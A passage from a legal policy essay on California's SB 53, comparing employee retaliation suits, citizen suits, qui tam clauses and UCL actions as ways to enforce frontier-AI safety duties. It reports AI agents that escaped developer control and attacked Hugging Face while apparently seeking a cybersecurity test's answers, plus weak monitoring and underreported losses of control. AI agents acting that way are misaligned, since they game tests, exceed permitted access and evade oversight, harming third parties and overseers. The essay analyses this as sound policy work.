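The companies could supply better evidence themselves. When Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he wanted to see whether it promised statistics on how often staff use the internal channels and what happens to their reports. SB 53 requires large developers to share reports with their directors but doesn't require them to publish any numbers. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one unnamed developer responded with a cease-and-desist letter,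 according to The Information.

### Forecasts and invoices

Investigators can check a fraud report against invoices, bank transfers and victims' losses, but a warning about catastrophic risk is a forecast. If a researcher warns that a model might help someone build a weapon, and the company releases it and nothing happens for a year, neither side has been proved right. Officials may hesitate to act on such a report, and employees who expect that may not make one. Doubt that anyone would act was already a deterrent in at least 40 percent of Beri and Baker's cases. Awards are also hard to pay when a danger breaks no law, since there is no penalty to share.

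But much of what employees can report under SB 53 is past conduct, such as a company's failure to run the tests in its framework. The company's records should show whether it ran them, much as invoices would in a fraud case. Nuclear and aviation employees also warn of accidents that have not happened, and their retaliation claims don't fail noticeably more often than claims about fraud. Nuclear engineers, though, work under detailed federal rules and can often name the one their employer broke. The evidence therefore probably applies well to an AI employee who reports that the company broke a promise, and much less well to one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

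The lack of past victims may also make insiders more important. Outsiders exposed most of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study, and they could do so because companies publish accounts and customers notice when they have been cheated. A journalist cannot see a model that a company uses only internally. Once a model is on sale, outside researchers can test it for dangerous abilities, though they can't see which tests the company skipped.

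### When only a few people know

Beri and Baker's typical case involved an organisation with tens of thousands of employees. At an AI company, perhaps eight people know that a particular test did not take place. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. Somebody is almost certain to report it if 200 people know, but the chance is only about 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸) if eight know.

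The same arithmetic supports stronger incentives. If a reward or better protection raised each person's chance of reporting from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report would barely change in the group of 200 but would rise to 57 percent in the group of eight. Evidence from large companies could therefore understate what incentives would achieve at a small one. However, the arithmetic assumes that people decide independently, and real colleagues talk to each other. If the first one to complain loses her job, the other seven will notice and may be less willing to report.

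Members of a small group are easier to identify, but they also understand the danger well, so their reports should be more credible than those of a clerk who notices an odd payment. They can also act together, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter did.

Employees might tell outside reviewers more than they would say through a reporting channel. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. They also warn that staff may censor themselves in these interviews. Section 1107.1 does not protect such interviews.

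### Equity and the job market

The whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' study lost a few thousand dollars a year. The AI engineer in the earlier example lost $1,875,000, most of it in unvested shares. The $140,000 that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect would cover about 7 percent of that. Her colleagues also have a reason to resent her, since a safety scandal could cut the value of their own shares.

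The job market adds to the harm whistleblowers face. In Dey and colleagues' study, 42 percent of whistleblowers worked in a different industry years after filing their suits. An accountant can move from a hospital to a bank and remain an accountant, but someone who specialises in testing frontier models has only a few possible employers, and the people who run them know each other.

The opposite case is also reasonable, because AI engineers are in such demand that many would find a well-paid job within months, even if not in safety. Those who joined early may already be rich enough to risk speaking up. That will be true of more people now that SpaceX and Anthropic are publicly traded, because staff can eventually sell their vested shares. Unvested shares and fear of losing access to the work will still hold them back.

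The moral motives in Beri and Baker's cases suggest that these employees care about more than money. Kokotajlo risked his equity without any hope of an award. A legislature can't count on many people doing the same, but it doesn't have to cover their whole loss to persuade more of them. A researcher who already wants to report might need only the certainty that she would recover her salary and shares, which Section 1107.1 does not offer.

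## Whether employee suits can stand in for citizen suits

SB 53 gives outsiders no lawsuit of their own. A defender of that choice could argue that California doesn't need one, because employees can do the same work better. The argument has four premises:

1. Insiders see violations before anyone else.
2. Protection from retaliation, and fee awards for their lawyers, bring them forward.
3. Their lawsuits expose violations or get them corrected.
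4. They bring fewer weak cases, and leak fewer secrets, than the general public would.

Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made a related case for whistleblowers well before any state regulated frontier AI. Writing about algorithms that discriminate, she argued that some of the accountability had to come from inside the industry because legislators were reluctant to act and companies knew far more about their systems than the public did. But she wanted whistleblowers to supplement public regulation, while proponents of the substitution argument use them as a reason to keep other plaintiffs out.

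### What insiders see

Katyal's article gives an example of why outsiders miss violations. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union accused Facebook of letting employers show job adverts only to men. The women affected were hard to identify because, as the group's lawyer put it, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." The public would have the same trouble noticing that a company had skipped a safety test.

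But who is best placed to spot a breach of SB 53 depends on which duty was breached. A victim noticed the Hugging Face attack first. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The Midas Project, also an outsider, based its accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex largely on what OpenAI had published.

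| Breach of SB 53 | Who could notice it |
|---|---|
| No published framework or transparency report | Anyone |
| A materially changed framework, published without a justification | Anyone who kept the old version |
| A promised test or safeguard skipped | Mostly staff |
| A critical safety incident not reported to the state | Staff, since the reports are confidential, though a victim may know of the incident |
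| A false statement about catastrophic risk | Staff who know the facts, or an outsider if the company's own documents conflict |

Insiders are better placed to detect skipped tests and unreported incidents, which are probably the most dangerous breaches. They may also see the cause of an accident before it happens. For example, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. But when anyone can see a breach, it makes little sense to depend on an employee who could lose her job for pointing it out.

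### Whether they come forward

There is little evidence that protection alone brings people forward. The better evidence is about rewards, which SB 53 doesn't offer. Fee awards help only employees who already have a claim.

A defender of employee suits could reply that this standard is too demanding, because there are few frontier developers and one good report about each serious breach would be enough. Protection may also work invisibly, by deterring managers from punishing employees who report.

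That reply supports employee reports, but the substitution argument depends on employee lawsuits. Suppose again that eight people know about a skipped test and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, so the chance of at least one report is 34 percent. If the company punishes half of those who report and half of those it punishes sue, the chance of at least one lawsuit is about 10 percent. If stronger protection doubles each person's chance of reporting and halves the company's rate of retaliation, the chance of a report rises to 57 percent, but the chance of a lawsuit stays at about 10 percent.

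These numbers are invented, but they show why an effective anti-retaliation law may produce many more reports without producing more lawsuits. If the law cut retaliation by more than half, lawsuits would become rarer. Citizen suits don't have this problem because they depend on the violation, not on how the company treats the person who noticed it.

### What their lawsuits achieve

Since a retaliation verdict doesn't decide whether the company broke a safety law, anyone who argues that employee suits can replace citizen suits has to rely on the suits' other effects. Devin Kim's complaint, for example, put detailed allegations about xAI on the public record. An employee could also negotiate safety measures as part of her settlement, perhaps by accepting less money if the company hires outside testers.

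Such a settlement would be hard to monitor and enforce because the employee has usually left by then and can't see whether the company keeps its promise, and nobody else could enforce it. Her lawyer, who may be working for a share of the money, has little reason to suggest this kind of settlement.

A better argument for employee suits is that they expose wrongdoing, but lawsuits expose it slowly, and exposure works only if somebody else then acts. Katyal describes how Christopher Wylie revealed in 2018 that his former firm, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters. He went to the press, risking a lawsuit for breaking his nondisclosure agreements, and federal inquiries followed. He had left the firm years earlier, so he had no dismissal to sue over. Section 1107.1 would not protect an AI employee who went to the press.

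### Weak cases and leaked secrets

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, once let any member of the public sue, harmed or not. In the early 2000s a small firm called the Trevor Law Group used it to sue a large number of car repair shops and restaurants, often over minor violations it had found in government records, and then pressed them for quick settlements. Voters responded in 2004 with Proposition 64, which limits private UCL suits to people who have lost money or property.

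Nobody could mass-produce retaliation suits that way, because each needs an employee who made a report and then suffered for it. But a suit can meet those conditions whether or not the company did anything dangerous. The researcher at Birch could sue even though Birch had run its tests, while the researcher at Alder could not, because Alder skipped its tests but punished nobody. Other limits would suit safety cases better. The Clean Water Act, for example, requires a citizen to give the government and the polluter 60 days' notice before suing, and bars the suit if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation.

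The worry about secrets is more serious. If anyone could sue, rival developers could too, and a company that had lost customers to Alder could demand Alder's test records as evidence. A judge could restrict those records to outside lawyers and experts, but some risk would remain. A retaliation suit exposes less, especially if the company concedes that the employee had reasonable cause for her report. The worry hardly applies to breaches that can be proved without secret evidence, such as a missing transparency report.

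### What a citizen suit adds

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) is an example of a citizen suit that worked well. Environmental groups sued the owner of a South Carolina waste incinerator that had exceeded its permit's mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge imposed a $405,800 penalty, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the groups had been entitled to sue.

A similar suit against Alder would be mainly about the missing tests. The judge could order Alder to run them, and the plaintiff would be an organisation with no career or unvested shares at stake.

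The suit against Laidlaw was possible partly because polluters must measure their discharges and file the results publicly. SB 53 requires developers to publish their promises, but not the records that would show whether they kept them. A group suing Alder would have to start with only a suspicion of a violation, and a judge might dismiss the case before the group could demand any documents.

Standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a personal stake in the case, would be another obstacle in federal court. The plaintiffs in *Laidlaw* included people who had stopped fishing and swimming in the river. Someone who merely fears an untested model has no comparable injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court added that an advocacy group "cannot spend its way into standing" by devoting money to fighting the conduct it opposes. These limits would matter most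 if Congress put a citizen suit into a federal AI law. California's courts can grant standing more generously, and four nonprofits asked them to do so in November 2026.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the UCL. The groups want a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January.

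Because California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers "unlawful" business practices, a plaintiff can "borrow" another statute or rule and ask a court to forbid a practice that breaks it, even if that statute or rule gives private people no right to sue. A private plaintiff can win an injunction and the return of money the business wrongly took, but not damages or penalties.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, or systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. As described there, their case does not seem to depend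 on SB 53.

To sue, the nonprofits must have lost money or property because of the practices they challenge. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. That argument would probably fail in federal court, but the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending must serve the group's existing mission and not be part of the litigation. The companies could answer that a group that already campaigned about AI was only doing its ordinary work.

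The remedy may be a bigger problem. California judges have sometimes declined to hear UCL cases that would require them to regulate a complex field. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a court refused to determine whether nursing homes had enough staff and left the matter to the state's health department. Deciding whether five companies may build any new models would be a much larger task.

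The case also shows the limits of what outsiders know. Platkin LLP opens the complaint with press reports of AI agents attacking a university library, entering an Australian health database and sending false information to the police in Philadelphia. It then quotes warnings from the companies' own executives, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". These are good reasons to worry, but they don't show that a particular company skipped a particular safeguard it had promised. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

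### Borrowing SB 53

A narrower UCL suit could be based on a violation of SB 53 itself and ask a judge to order one developer to follow its own framework. The developer would cite section 22757.15, which allows a civil action for the penalty to be brought "only by the Attorney General".

That clause probably does not block the suit. It reserves the penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff cannot collect anyway, and does not mention injunctions. SB 53 also states that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, and the UCL is much older.

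The California Supreme Court has said that another law does not block a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) merely by failing to authorise it; the law must actually bar the claim. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the court let a private plaintiff use the UCL against shops that sold cigarettes to minors, although only public prosecutors could enforce the underlying criminal statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), it let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law.

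The developer's best authority would be *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), which confirmed that plaintiffs can't use the UCL to get around a firm bar on private claims under the state's insurance code. The developer would argue that the Legislature considered who should enforce SB 53 and chose one official. But the Legislature wrote a firm bar into California's consumer privacy act, which provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action "under any other law", and SB 53 contains no such provision.

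The lost-money rule would then determine who could sue. A customer might qualify by showing that she paid for a chatbot because she believed the company's claim about outside testing. In *Kwikset* (2011), buyers of locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." had lost enough to sue. But few chatbot subscribers read safety frameworks. A watchdog like the Midas Project might have taken the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute to court this way, but it would have needed to show that the breach had cost it money.

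If Alder fired its researcher for reporting the missing tests, she could use the UCL against the retaliation, as Kim has done, but probably not to make Alder run the tests. She would have lost money because of the firing, not because of the missing tests. A rival company might have a better claim than she would to an order requiring the tests.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, four days after the nonprofits did. His case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. The platform's investigators concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

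His legal claims are similar to the nonprofits'. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, but he doesn't have to show lost money or property. He also asks for much more. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists court orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, restitution, surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

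Press accounts of the suit mention no claim for SB 53's penalty, but Bonta's lawyers may be able to use the act anyway. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for. If that document is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53, they are alleging a violation of the act. Through the UCL, the state could ask a judge to order the monitoring, a remedy that SB 53's penalty clause does not provide.

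The UCL's penalties could also be larger, depending on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted only the roughly 80 times OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or about $400,000. But judges can also count each misleading message. California's Court of Appeal upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on that basis in a 2022 case over pelvic mesh implants.

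OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out, and it also defended its record. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against instructions (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

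On 29 September, before Bonta sued, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack. Its lawyers also appear in the November suit by the four groups. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. LASST also relies on a statute, in force since January, under which a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

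So outsiders reached court seven weeks before the state did. They did not have to wait for an answer to a subpoena, but had less evidence than a subpoena might produce.

### What an employee's lawsuit would have changed

The state's complaint mentions employees mainly because they publicly warned about losing control of AI. Anyone could have quoted that warning, and it doesn't show who knew about the poor monitoring or when.

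Suppose OpenAI had fired one of the two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring, and she had sued under section 1107.1 in June 2026. Her complaint might have drawn the state's attention a few weeks before the attack, and a judge might have reinstated her by July. But the judge would not have ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents, so the attack could easily have happened anyway.

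Her lawsuit would have been more useful after the attack. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a dated warning to named executives would be strong evidence for that. The warning would also help LASST, because the computer crime law covers those who act "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Insiders might also know about incidents that remain secret. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public.

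An employee's suit might therefore have shortened the state's fight over subpoenas, but it would not have replaced the state's case or the nonprofits' challenge to developing new models at all. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not punish the two employees for their warning, so they had no grounds to sue. A call to the Attorney General's hotline would have given the state the same information sooner.

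Public lawsuits can also affect a company before any judge rules. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, though the timing doesn't prove that the request caused the pause. The pause lasted from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's report on the California complaint. A lawsuit demanding one engineer's job back would be unlikely to put similar pressure on a company.

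### Ways to combine them

California could keep employee suits and strengthen the measures around them. The table compares SB 53's current arrangement with three alternatives, using the example of Alder, where nobody was punished.

| Arrangement | Could a judge rule on the missing tests if the Attorney General did nothing? | What the plaintiff could win | What the plaintiff risks |
|---|---|---|---|
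| Employee suits beside the Attorney General, as now | No, unless a UCL suit succeeds | Nothing, unless Alder punishes her | Her career, once she reports |
| Employee-only right to enforce safety duties | Yes | An order to run the tests, and legal fees | Her career |
| Qui tam clause | Yes | The same order and fees, and a share of the penalty | Her career, partly offset by the reward |
| Citizen suit | Yes, if the plaintiff learned enough to sue | An order and legal fees | The cost of the lawsuit |

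The present arrangement can work if the Attorney General has good information and is willing to act on it. It would work better if employees who sued had to send him a copy of the complaint, and if section 1107.1 clearly provided for damages. But the Attorney General alone would still decide whether to enforce the safety duties. Bonta has sued one frontier developer over a very public attack, but a future Attorney General might not care about a quietly skipped test.

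An employee-only right to sue would let current and former staff ask a judge to make the company comply, whether or not it had punished them. It would limit suits to people who already know the company's secrets, and it would give Alder's researcher a claim. But she would be suing her own employer, probably under her own name, for an order that would bring her no money. Former employees might use such a right, but few current ones would.

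The Legislature could reduce that risk by letting a nonprofit sue based on an insider's sworn statement, which the judge would read in private. The case could then draw on the insider's knowledge without the insider having to risk a career by being the plaintiff, though the developer might still guess who made the statement. Section 1107.1 doesn't currently protect an insider's report to a nonprofit, so the Legislature would have to add that protection. It would also need to set rules on which groups qualify, so that a rival developer couldn't set one up.

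A qui tam clause would give employees the financial reward they now lack, though the present $1 million maximum penalty is far too low to make up for a lost career. The Attorney General would also see every case first and could ask a judge to end a weak one, which answers the objection about weak cases better than limiting suits to people who have suffered retaliation.

For breaches that anyone can see, such as a missing framework, an ordinary citizen suit with 60 days' notice would be simpler than any of these. It would put few secrets at risk, and many companies would presumably publish the framework before the 60 days ran out.

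Whichever arrangement it chose, the Legislature would also need to decide what to do about the UCL. If courts allow private plaintiffs to base UCL claims on violations of SB 53, outsiders who have lost money can already ask a judge to enforce it, with no notice period and no limit on suits by rivals. The Legislature could bar these claims with a sentence like the one in the privacy act, but unless it created another way for private parties to sue, only the Attorney General could then enforce the safety duties.
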